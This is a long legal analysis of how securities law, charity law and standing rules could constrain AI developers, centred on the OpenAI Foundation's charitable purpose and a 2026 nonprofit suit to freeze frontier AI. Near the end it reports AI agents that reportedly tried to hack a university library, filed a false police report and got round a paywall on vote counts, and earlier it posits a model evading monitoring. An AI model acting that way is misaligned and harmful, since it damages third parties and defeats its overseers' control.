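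Diversification can also make investors want AI released sooner. The same fund owns chipmakers, cloud providers and businesses that hope AI will cut their costs. If the delay cost those companies more than $2 billion in total, the fund would be better off with an immediate release. The fund would also give too little weight to the worst disasters, because deaths lower the value of a portfolio only if they lower profits, and a fund cannot lose more than everything it owns.

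Slowing down one developer might just help its rivals, so a diversified investor would do better to press all of them at once. But a campaign to slow AI development across competing companies could face claims like those that Texas and ten other states brought in 2024 against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers. The states alleged that the managers had used their stakes to make competing coal companies cut production.

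Lawsuits give some indication of what worries shareholders. In June 2026, investors sued Microsoft, alleging that it made overly rosy claims about its Copilot assistant and its partnership with OpenAI and hid weakness in its cloud business (Okemwa, 2026, *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*). Their complaint is about disappointing growth, so a board trying to avoid another like it would have no reason to slow down.

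### When a safety claim misleads investors

Securities law discourages companies from making false statements about safety, but it doesn't require them to be safe. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a false statement of material fact in the registration statement for a share offering, which includes the prospectus, even if the company believed the statement. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably. For other statements, such as a blog post about a new model, investors generally have to sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

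Courts usually dismiss claims that a company misled shareholders with broad statements of its values, which courts call puffery. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of its ethics code, shareholders argued that the company's praise for the code had misled them. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected the claim in 2017, because the code expressed aspirations that could not be objectively false. Courts would probably treat a promise to develop AI "for the long term benefit of humanity" the same way.

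Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that safety came first and cited figures showing low accident rates. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Investors sued, and a federal court let the suit proceed, partly because they alleged that the figures were false. The case settled for $265 million. An AI developer takes a similar risk if it states that it tests every model for dangerous biological capabilities before release, because the statement is false if it skipped the tests for even one model.

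A company can be liable for a statement of opinion, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate", if it does not hold that opinion. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, it can also be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion and the omission makes the statement misleading. For example, investors might reasonably assume that someone had tested the safeguards, so the statement could mislead them if no one had and the company did not say so.

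Risk warnings protect a company only if it is honest about what has already happened. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so its investors could hardly claim that they weren't told AI was dangerous. But in 2021 the same California appeals court revived a suit against Alphabet, which had described security failures as a risk while allegedly concealing one it had already found. A developer could face a similar claim if it warned that its models might evade monitoring when it knew that one already had. Federal law also gives listed companies some protection for forecasts, but not for those made in an initial public offering.

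Damages under section 11 depend on the share price. If Anthropic's shares fell from the $83 offer price to $60 and investors sued over a false safety claim, the loss would be $23 a share, or about $26 billion across the 1.127 billion shares in the offering. The company could reduce that sum by proving that part of the fall had other causes. Buyers must also trace their shares to the offering, which is difficult once insiders' older shares are also trading. If the price stayed above $83, investors who still held their shares could not claim damages under section 11, even if the company's models had turned out to be dangerous.

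## Charitable purpose and the conversion of charitable assets

The OpenAI Foundation's directors must use everything the charity owns, including its stake in OpenAI, for the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. The Foundation has no shareholders who could sue over a fall in its value. Most of the law on what the directors' duty requires developed around hospitals, colleges and health insurers whose boards wanted to sell their assets and use the money for something else.

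California applies the rule strictly. Its courts treat all of a charitable corporation's assets as held in trust for the purposes in its articles, even if the donors attached no conditions. Delaware, where the Foundation is incorporated, is somewhat more relaxed. Its Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that corporate law, rather than the stricter law of trusts, sets the standard for a charitable corporation's directors, but that they have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. The groups that petitioned California's attorney general in 2025 disputed whether Delaware law should govern OpenAI's charity. OpenAI declined to argue the point while it was in talks with both states.

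### The duty of obedience

Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, founded in 1869, was a highly regarded specialist and teaching hospital in New York. In January 1999 a cancer center made an unexpected offer for its buildings. By May the board had accepted $41 million from the cancer center and a property developer. The board planned to close the hospital and spend the money on clinics in poor neighborhoods. A New York charity that wants to sell substantially all its assets needs approval, and must show that the terms are fair and reasonable and that the sale will promote its purposes.

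In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), Justice Bernard Fried of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, refused to let a charitable hospital sell its property and spend the money on clinics. He wrote that a charity's directors have a duty of obedience to its mission, and that turning away from the mission should be "a carefully chosen option of last resort". The hospital's board noticed what the land was worth, decided to sell, and only then looked for a new mission to spend the money on. It commissioned a business plan for the clinics only after the state's health department asked for one.

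Meanwhile, other hospital groups had offered to keep the hospital open. One of them, Continuum, would have covered all the hospital's losses for five years but wanted the existing directors to resign. Fried thought the board had confused preserving the hospital with preserving itself. Another of the groups, Lenox Hill, later became the hospital's sponsor, according to the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp* (2004).

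Lawyers disagree about whether obedience is a separate duty. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, listed it beside care and loyalty. In *Unruly Boards*, Faul and Kumaran (2026) would stop treating it as a separate duty because they find it impractical and largely redundant, but would keep it as a principle behind the other two. *Obedience as the Foundation* also treats it as the basis of care and loyalty, but considers that a reason to recognize three duties instead of two. Michigan courts rarely mention obedience, and the State Bar of Michigan says it is unclear which duty it belongs to.

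The American Law Institute's *Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, a restatement that courts may follow but need not, sets out a single body of law for charities of every legal form. It makes a charity's mission part of the duty of loyalty. A fiduciary must act in good faith and in a way she reasonably believes to be in the charity's best interests "in light of its purposes" (quoted in Aprill and Horwitz, 2025, *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*). Under the official comment, reproduced in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law*, directors owe their duties to the purposes because a charity usually has no identifiable beneficiaries who could enforce them. *Nonprofit Governance*, an outline for lawyers, points out that an earlier draft from the institute also avoided the phrase "duty of obedience" but still required directors to use the assets for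 the stated purposes.

The label makes little difference to what the OpenAI Foundation's directors have to do. Under either view, keeping the organization going is not an end in itself, and according to the restatement's comment, dissolving a charity and giving its assets to a similar one sometimes serves its purposes better. Both views also require a director who sits on the company's board to put the charity's purposes first when she acts for the charity. The label could matter more if someone sued the directors for damages, because charter waivers do not cover disloyalty.

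### Changing the purpose

A court can stop a charity's board from putting the charity's money to a use the board thinks is better. In 1971 the nonprofit that ran Queen of Angels, a Los Angeles hospital, leased the hospital to a private operator for at least 25 years, at a rent that would rise to $1 million a year or more. It wanted to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the California Court of Appeal ruled that the nonprofit could not abandon the hospital for clinics. Its articles of incorporation described a hospital and never mentioned clinics. It had also run a hospital continuously since 1927, told the tax authorities that this was its business, and raised money from the public on that basis.

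The judges were willing to assume that the clinics were just as worthy, but considered that irrelevant. The nonprofit could keep running a hospital, or it could stop and hand its assets to a successor. The judges relied on a 1964 decision about a college of osteopathy whose trustees wanted to make it a conventional medical school. California's Supreme Court had let a challenge to that plan proceed, although nobody had suggested that conventional medicine was less worth teaching.

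Massachusetts was more permissive. Hahnemann Hospital, founded in 1892 to practise homeopathy, planned to sell its hospital to a for-profit company and become a grant-maker. It amended its purposes to include anything that promotes public health. In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court read the state's statute as allowing such an amendment by a two-thirds vote of the members, and refused to add a requirement that the new purpose further the old one.

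The board could not, however, spend gifts made before the amendment, or sale proceeds that came from them, on the wider purpose. In its by-laws, Hahnemann had adopted the terms of a large donor's trust and promised never to depart from them. The ruling depended on this unusual by-law, but the judges also warned, without deciding the point, that if boards could redirect old gifts simply by amending the charter, the public could not rely on its donations going to similar causes. They agreed with the attorney general that people who give to a home for abandoned animals do not expect a later board to take up vivisection.

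If a charitable purpose has failed, a court can redirect the property under a doctrine called cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Bowditch's *Modifying or Lifting Fund Restrictions* (2024) lists the usual grounds: the purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. Its example is a fund for free hospital beds that predates Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Worcester Memorial Hospital v. Attorney General* (1958), a hospital that had become impracticable to maintain sought approval under the doctrine to merge with another in the same town. A board cannot use cy pres merely because it prefers a new project. The doctrine would be of little use to a board that wanted to abandon OpenAI's purpose, because that purpose can hardly fail while anyone is still developing advanced AI.

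OpenAI has already changed its stated purpose once. Its 2015 certificate committed it to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and to seeking to open-source that technology for the public benefit "when applicable". A restated certificate in 2020 replaced this with the purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, including by conducting or funding AI research. The *Hahnemann* judges' warning implies that gifts made before 2020 might still be tied to the older wording. But this would be a weak basis for a claim over all of the charity's assets, because donors gave roughly $130 million in total, the two purposes overlap heavily, and "when applicable" gave the board wide discretion to keep its technology private.

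### What a purpose this broad forbids

Queen of Angels had to run a hospital because its articles named one. OpenAI's certificate names only an outcome, which leaves the Foundation much more freedom, but some choices would still breach the purpose:

- selling the Foundation's shares to its directors or their friends for less than they are worth
- spending the whole fortune on something worthy that has nothing to do with AI, such as ordinary hospitals
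- supporting a release that the directors themselves expect to leave most people worse off, because it will raise the value of the Foundation's stake.

Real disputes would rarely be so clear, because the purpose is broad enough to justify either releasing or withholding a risky model. *Nonprofit Governance* notes that New York applies the business judgment rule to charities as well as businesses.

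A purpose can be too vague to enforce. In *Morice v. Bishop of Durham*, English judges in the early nineteenth century refused to uphold a bequest for "objects of benevolence and liberality", partly because no court could have told whether the bishop was misusing the money. OpenAI's purpose is more definite because it concerns a particular technology and requires the benefits to reach everyone.

A court could also enforce it without deciding what is best for humanity. Fried examined how the board had reached its decision, without having to rule that an eye hospital does more good than clinics. He found no prior study of the clinics, an adviser with a stake in the outcome, and serious offers that the board had dismissed. A judge could similarly ask whether the Foundation's directors had read the safety evaluations and considered alternatives to release. The restatement's test helps because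 it requires a director's belief to be objectively reasonable as well as sincere.

The *Queen of Angels* judges also used the charity's conduct and public statements to interpret its purpose. OpenAI has made many such statements, including its 2018 Charter, a set of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful developer that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI cited the Charter to California's attorney general as the source of its mission, so it could not easily dismiss the document as marketing. A Delaware judge might still give the Charter less weight than a California judge would. The charitable purpose is most useful for challenging self-dealing and careless decisions, and much less useful against a board that studied the evidence and made a poor decision.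 In either case, someone with standing has to bring the challenge.

### What counts as a conversion

A conversion transfers a charity's business or property to private, profit-seeking owners. In the crudest form, the charity gives it away, as in a complaint before the Supreme Court of California, which alleged that a nonprofit called Medicine Lodge had dissolved in 1961 and given its land to its own members. In a lawful conversion, the charity or a replacement charity receives something of equal value and must use it for the same or a similar purpose.

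In a sale of assets, the charity sells its business and continues to exist, holding the proceeds, as both the Manhattan hospital and Hahnemann planned to do. In a change of form, the nonprofit itself becomes a business corporation, so its value has to go to a separate charity. Several Blue Cross health insurers converted this way.

Dilution of control is harder to spot. The charity keeps its shares in a business but gives up some of its power over it, for instance by letting investors elect directors or letting the business issue them new voting shares. The charity still has control if its share of the votes falls from 100% to 60%, but may lose it if that share later falls to 40%. Neither step looks much like a sale, and the charity's accounts may even improve if the business is growing.

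In its 2025 letter, OpenAI said its recapitalization was "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind". It argued that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, and that the nonprofit's charitable assets consisted mainly of equity, which nobody was diverting to private use. It said the nonprofit had received a fair price, based on an independent valuation, when it moved assets into the for-profit business in 2019. OpenAI also rejected comparisons with the health-care conversions of the 1990s, partly because California has a special statute on the sale of nonprofit health facilities.

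OpenAI is right about the statute, but *Queen of Angels* rested on the general law of charities. OpenAI's main argument depends on how much control the nonprofit actually kept. An inventory of charitable assets that lists the shares but omits the power to run the company would not record any dilution of that power.

### The tests

States word their tests differently, but mostly ask whether the charity gets a fair price, whether the people who decided were independent, whether the state had proper notice, and where the money will go. Fried used a Nebraska statute on hospital sales as a guide. The statute covers the board's diligence, the fairness of its procedure, conflicts of interest among directors and advisers, and value.

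In the Manhattan case, the board accepted $41 million within weeks of opening the bidding, although appraisers had valued the real estate alone at $46 million to $55 million, assuming about a year on the market. Fried was prepared to accept that the real estate might have been fairly valued, but he objected that nobody had valued the hospital as a working business, or its name. The board's adviser had reported that the business was worth nothing, although Lenox Hill was offering to put at least $3 million a year into it for ten years.

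That adviser would be paid only if there was a deal, and would then earn 1% of its value, or about $410,000 at the final price. At least two directors did not know this. One of the adviser's bankers also pulled out of a meeting with Continuum when he learned that the attorney general's staff would be there. In *Queen of Angels*, the hospital's board had accepted a $16 million claim from an associated order of nuns for their past work, and settled it by promising pensions to all the order's elderly sisters, including those who had never worked at the hospital. The court struck down the pensions because the claim had no reasonable basis.

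Some charities fail to meet even the simplest requirement, which is to notify the state. After *Hahnemann*, Massachusetts passed a statute that requires a charity to notify the Massachusetts Attorney General before it disposes of substantially all its property and materially changes its activities. The lawyer Jennifer Gallop says the notice period is at least 30 days and warns that many charities have never heard of the rule. New York requires approval, which since 2014 can come from the attorney general instead of a court.

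Timing matters as much as notice. The Manhattan hospital had ended its training program and asked regulators for permission to close before it went to court. Fried observed that if the regulators had agreed before he ruled, a victory for the sale's opponents would have been worthless, because he could hardly have ordered a closed hospital to reopen. An AI company can create similar pressure by raising money that investors may withdraw if the restructuring fails.

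When charitable assets are sold, the charitable purpose generally carries over to the proceeds. California's attorney general imposed conditions on a 1997 deal that left a nonprofit hospital in Riverside with cash and a 25% interest in another company. Montgomery (2021), a lawyer who wrote to the attorney general about changing those conditions, says the nonprofit had to amend its articles to govern how it used the assets it had held before the deal. When the attorney general approved the sale of another hospital, Emanuel Medical Center, under a 2013 agreement, the approval also covered the articles and bylaws of a health endowment. Consumer Reports' *Keeping the Trust* (2013) describes a South Dakota dispute in which the state's highest court went further, holding that the profits from selling a community hospital must stay in the community and that the hospital's articles bind whoever acquires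 it.

### Two health insurers

Blue Cross of California is the closest precedent for OpenAI. In 1993 this nonprofit insurer moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, sold about 20% of it to the public and kept the rest. Blue Cross argued that it owed the public nothing because it was still a nonprofit and had not converted. Regulators and consumer groups disagreed. Blue Cross initially offered about $100 million, but when the full conversion went through in 1996, the amount had grown to more than $3 billion, which endowed the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

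The thirtyfold increase came from basing the charity's claim on the value of the whole business instead of treating it as a voluntary donation. The case also shows how long a nonprofit can deny that it is converting while a for-profit subsidiary takes over its work. The new foundations gradually sold their WellPoint stock to fund health grants, so they did not keep control of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

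WellPoint later tried to buy CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. CareFirst proposed to convert into a for-profit company and sell itself for $1.37 billion, and its executives stood to receive tens of millions of dollars in bonuses. In March 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the proposal. He was not satisfied that the price was fair, and he criticized the board for neglecting its nonprofit mission and failing to establish that CareFirst needed to convert. The state legislature then rewrote the insurer's mission and barred another conversion attempt for five years.

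Larsen could reject the deal because Maryland law required CareFirst to justify it and get his approval. AI developers face no comparable statute in California or Delaware. An attorney general there who opposes a restructuring has to negotiate or go to court, and so has more reason to settle for conditions.

### The price of control

A price that is fair for the shares alone may be too low for a charity that is also giving up control. Suppose a company has 100 million shares that trade at $100 each, so the market values it at $10 billion. A charity owns 30% of the shares and has a special right to elect the whole board, and it uses that right to hold back products it considers unsafe. The investors who own the other 70% believe the company would be worth $13 billion without this restraint.

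They offer to buy the charity's shares at the market price, $3 billion in total, if it also gives up its right to elect the board. An appraiser who looked only at the share price would call that fair. But the investors' holdings would rise from $7 billion to $13 billion, so the most they could pay without losing money is:

$$\$13\text{ billion} - \$7\text{ billion} = \$6\text{ billion}$$

At the market price, the charity receives half of that and the investors keep the other $3 billion, all of which comes from removing the charity's control. A control premium is the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run a company, and here it could be up to $3 billion. The charity could not expect to get all of it, since the investors would then have no reason to buy, and the $13 billion is only an estimate. But directors who never asked for a premium would have repeated the Manhattan board's mistake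 of valuing the building without considering the hospital.

The charity can lose out in the same way without selling any shares. If it gives up only its right to elect the board, its 30% stake rises in value to $3.9 billion and it records a gain of $900 million, but the other investors gain $2.1 billion without paying for it.

A genuine rival bid can help to value control. In February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI told California's attorney general that the bid was a sham and would have been irrelevant anyway because control was not changing hands.

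### Whether money can replace control

In the example, the investors would earn their extra $3 billion by selling products that the charity thinks are unsafe. If those products did $9 billion of expected harm to outsiders, even the full $6 billion would not make up for it, unless the charity could spend the money unusually well.

Many charities can sell an asset for money without harming their purpose. A foundation that owns shares in a department store for the dividends loses nothing if it sells them at a good price. Blue Cross of California was nearly in that position. It had come to operate much like its commercial competitors, and $3 billion for health grants may well have done more for Californians than control of one insurer among many. The hospitals were different because running a hospital was their charitable purpose.

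OpenAI's certificate does not mention control of a company, so the Foundation's directors could argue that control is only one means to their purpose and that money would achieve more. Tens of billions of dollars could pay for safety research and independent testing across the whole industry, whereas control of one developer does not slow its rivals. Control is also of little use if the directors never exercise it, or if employees and investors can reverse their decisions, as they did in 2023. It is expensive to keep, too. OpenAI has argued since 2019 that without large amounts of outside capital it would fall behind companies with no charitable mission, which would leave the nonprofit in control of a company that no longer mattered.

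These arguments support giving investors better financial terms more than they support giving them control. They also don't account for how few substitutes control has. A grant-maker, however much money it has, cannot demand the evaluations of an unreleased model or order a company to delay it, and only a handful of organizations can do either at a leading developer. A charity that sells this control probably cannot buy it back, because the price will have risen with the company's value and the new owners need not sell.

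Fried's test of last resort suits this situation well. Before giving up control, the directors would have to explain why they could no longer use it to pursue the purpose, and how they would spend the money to reduce the same risks. A general promise to fund good causes would not be enough, just as the Manhattan board's plan for clinics, which it had not studied, was not enough.

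## Who can sue to enforce a charity's mission

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors gave up control of the company for too little, the people the charity is meant to benefit would lose something, but almost none of them could sue. A private trust has named beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees misuse the money, but a charity's beneficiaries are usually a large and changing group, and none of them has a right to a particular share. If each of them could sue, a charity might face thousands of lawsuits over one decision and be unable to settle them all. English law therefore had the Crown's attorney general sue on the public's behalf, and American states gave the same job to their own attorneys general.

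### What the attorneys general can do

California's Government Code section 12598 gives the state's attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets. The surrounding statute, beginning at section 12580, requires charities to register and file annual reports, and lets the attorney general demand documents and testimony. He can sue over a breach of charitable trust and suspend a charity's registration. He can also recover his reasonable legal costs, including experts' fees, from the charity and the individuals he sues. If he brings a frivolous case, the court may make the state pay the charity's costs.

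Delaware's attorney general relies more on the common law, which treats her as the representative of a charity's beneficiaries. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a predecessor used that role to challenge a family foundation's share deal. She can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but that threat is too drastic to be much use against a charity that controls a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Delaware does not require charities to register with her, so she has less routine information than California's attorney general.

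The OpenAI Foundation is incorporated in Delaware but operates in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI asserts California's authority over the charity but describes the directors' fiduciary duties as those of Delaware law. Neither attorney general's consent binds the other, so a charity in this position needs both to be satisfied, or at least unwilling to sue.

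### Directors, officers and members

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who else may sue over a breach of charitable trust: the charity itself, a member suing in its name, an officer, a director, anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general has made a relator. *Corporations Code Section 7142* has the same list for another type of nonprofit that holds charitable assets. Section 5142 was written for California charities, so a plaintiff suing over a charity incorporated in Delaware would first have to persuade a court that the section applies.

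Directors could sue even before the statute was enacted. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court let outvoted trustees sue over the conversion of an osteopathic college into a conventional medical school. It reasoned that an attorney general has many other duties and may never hear of a breach, whereas trustees are well placed to notice one. Because there are only a few trustees, letting them sue does not expose the charity to suits from the public at large.

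A dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation would be an unusually well-informed plaintiff, since she could have read the safety evaluations. But she would have to sue before leaving the board. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a director of a California foundation continue her suit against her colleagues after she lost her seat, because she had been in office when she filed. On that reasoning, the OpenAI directors who resigned after Altman's return in 2023 gave up their best way to sue.

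Some nonprofits have members, who elect the board and can sue on the charity's behalf much as shareholders can sue on a company's. But a charity whose directors choose their own successors may have no members.

### Donors and people with a special interest

Donors traditionally give up control of a gift once they have made it, including the right to sue over its use. The Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport up to $250,000 in matching grants for scholarships in medical fields. The university later closed its nursing school, and the foundation sued, alleging that the money had ended up in general funds. In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the foundation had not reserved a right to enforce the gift's terms, and left the matter to the attorney general.

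A New York appeals court took the opposite view in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). R. Brinkley Smithers had promised the hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment center, and the hospital had used part of the gift to buy a mansion to house it. The hospital decided to sell the building after his death. The attorney general negotiated a settlement that Smithers's widow considered too lenient. The court let her sue on behalf of his estate because an attorney general who represents the whole public may not care as much as a donor about the terms of one gift.

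California falls between the two. In 2005, its Court of Appeal let a donor sue over a $1 million gift for a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, because the gift agreement set conditions and named another recipient if the university failed to meet them. A donor to an AI charity who wants an enforceable promise should therefore get it in writing, preferably with a clause that sends the money elsewhere if the charity breaks the promise.

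Some courts also let people sue if they have a special interest in a charity, meaning a stake clearly different from the general public's. The Edes Home in Washington housed poor, elderly widows from Georgetown. When its trustees planned to close it and spend the money on other services, some of the widows it was meant to serve sued. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the District of Columbia's highest court let them proceed because they belonged to a small and sharply defined class and were challenging an extraordinary change rather than the home's daily management. A plan to give up control of OpenAI would be extraordinary enough, but the charity's purpose covers all of humanity, so its beneficiaries are not a small class.

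### Suing in the state's name

A private party with no such interest can ask California's attorney general for relator status. The relator sues in the state's name and normally pays for the case, but the attorney general keeps control of it. The attorney general's regulation, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 1*, requires the applicant to serve the application on the proposed defendant and file it with the attorney general within five days. The application must include a draft complaint, a statement of facts, legal arguments, and a notice inviting the defendant to explain why the attorney general should refuse.

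The attorney general then decides whether the suit would serve the public interest. Elon Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied in connection with their federal lawsuit against the company, and he refused on April 14, 2025 (OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025)). His office wrote in the refusal letter that Musk seemed to want the charitable assets for himself and that "as a general rule, a relator has no personal stake in the relief sought" (MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025)). Musk's lawyer replied that the attorney general had misunderstood Musk's February bid for the nonprofit, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was (Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025)). Musk's lawyers told the federal judge that the refusal was only preliminary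 and that they might challenge it in court (Harrison (2025), *Musk may challenge California on any decision not to join suit*). In June the attorney general's office declined to reconsider, saying that no statute provided for reconsideration and that it was answering only "as a courtesy" (MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025)).

The rule against a personal stake keeps competitors from using the state's authority, but it also excludes many of the people most willing to pay for such an expensive case. Donors and people with a special interest, by contrast, must show a personal stake.

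### The petitions over OpenAI

Anyone can ask an attorney general to act, but the attorney general is generally free to do nothing. Public Citizen's *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation* announced the consumer group's third letter to the office, which argued that OpenAI's for-profit affiliate effectively controlled the charity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking OpenAI about its plans in December 2024. That month Meta, a competitor, urged him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit, arguing that startups might otherwise enjoy tax privileges as nonprofits until they began to make money (The Markup (2025)).

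The coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations filed its *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* on April 9, 2025. The petition asked the attorney general to block the restructuring, value OpenAI's charitable assets and transfer them to charities independent of the company. It cited California's handling of health-care conversions in the 1990s as a precedent. Later that month, Not For Private Gain sent both attorneys general an open letter asking them to keep the nonprofit in control. Former OpenAI employees were among those who signed it.

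On May 5, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In its formal reply to the petition ten days later, it used this concession to argue that the petitioners wanted to stop a restructuring that nobody was planning, and to value the assets for a change of control that would not happen. It also said that paying employees in equity served the mission by attracting talent, and suggested that the petitioners' arguments echoed those of competitors who would profit from its downfall. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* counts nearly twenty mentions of Musk in the reply and interprets it as a rebuttal of his lawsuit more than of the petition.

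Neither attorney general sued, and in October 2025 both agreed, on conditions, not to oppose a revised plan. The petitioners got continued nonprofit control, at least formally, but not the transfer of assets to independent charities. It is hard to know how much they contributed, since Musk's lawsuit and the attorneys general's own inquiries added pressure in the same direction. California's agreement applies only to the attorney general and the nonprofit, so if OpenAI breaks it, the petitioners can only petition the attorney general again.

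### Should enforcement be left to the state?

Giving the state a near monopoly on enforcement protects charities from harassment. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose is so broad that someone could plausibly object to almost any model the company released. If anyone could sue, a rival could use lawsuits to slow OpenAI down. A single public enforcer can also settle a dispute for good. If every donor and advocacy group could reopen the 2025 agreements, OpenAI would have had less reason to make concessions in them.

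The main objection is that there are few enforcers. In *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), Lott, Boris and colleagues counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff working on charities in state offices nationwide. The United States had more than a million charities at the time, or roughly 3,000 for each employee. OpenAI is too prominent for an attorney general to overlook, and California can recover some of its costs, so in this case the shortage matters mainly for checking what a well-resourced company says about its models.

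Attorneys general are also politicians, and most of them are elected. In 2002 the charitable trust that controlled Hershey, the chocolate maker, tried to sell the company to diversify its investments. The sale was very unpopular in the company's home town, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop it. The trust then turned down an offer of $12.5 billion. The attorney general may have been right to worry about the town, but the trust existed to support a school. California's agreement with OpenAI similarly begins with the company's jobs, tax revenue and economic impact in the state, and includes a qualified promise to keep its headquarters there. These local interests have little to do with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

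Such trade-offs are hard to spot when the bargaining is private. Under California's regulations, the attorney general's formal responses to charities' notices go in a public file (California Attorney General), but the public cannot tell from a final letter which demands he dropped to get a deal.

The attorney general could answer some of these objections without a new law by granting relator status more readily to organizations with no commercial interest. They would provide money and expertise, and the attorney general could still stop a suit that turned into harassment. But this would not help much if the attorney general had already decided to settle.

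### The attempt to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, without needing the attorney general's permission. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of filing. They also want it to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

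The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The OpenAI Foundation is a defendant, but the claim does not depend on its charitable purpose, and it applies equally to Google and Meta, which have no charity above them. The plaintiffs therefore need not be directors, donors or relators. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

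- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors
- building artificial general intelligence, or AI far beyond human ability
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may lose control of.

Since 2004, a private plaintiff has had standing under this law only if it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The spending must be separate from the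 cost of the lawsuit. The Alliance for Secure AI may struggle to show such a loss because it was founded to work on AI, so dealing with AI's dangers hardly diverts its resources. The Irreplaceable Education Fund has a better claim if it can show which projects it put aside.

Suing in a state court also avoids the federal constitution's limits on standing. In September 2025, a federal judge cited those limits in dismissing a Hawaii resident's suit to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. He could amend most of his claims (Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025)).

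The nonprofits must then prove that the practices are unlawful or unfair. Their main theory is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health or property of a considerable number of people. Environmental groups have combined the same two bodies of law against ExxonMobil over plastic waste, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of that case continue (*Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). But that case concerns waste that already exists, and most of the harm alleged here has not happened yet.

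The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cites past harm from AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall protecting Georgia's vote counts. The incidents that open the complaint involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the case against Google and Meta would depend more heavily on predictions. The complaint quotes the defendants on future harm. Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the company's amended prospectus warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The companies will find it awkward to call these risks fanciful. But a general estimate about the future of AI does not prove that a particular company's next model will cause harm, or that stopping five American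 developers would prevent it.

The companies can also argue that California has already decided how to regulate them. Courts may not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but does not require them to stop development. The plaintiffs could answer that regulating an activity does not make every way of doing it legal. A judge would also have to define "more capable" and enforce the limit inside five companies, which courts are poorly equipped to do. Even if the nonprofits win, an order against agents breaking into other people's systems seems much more likely than a freeze, because such break-ins have already happened and the order would be easier to write. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were sceptical that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

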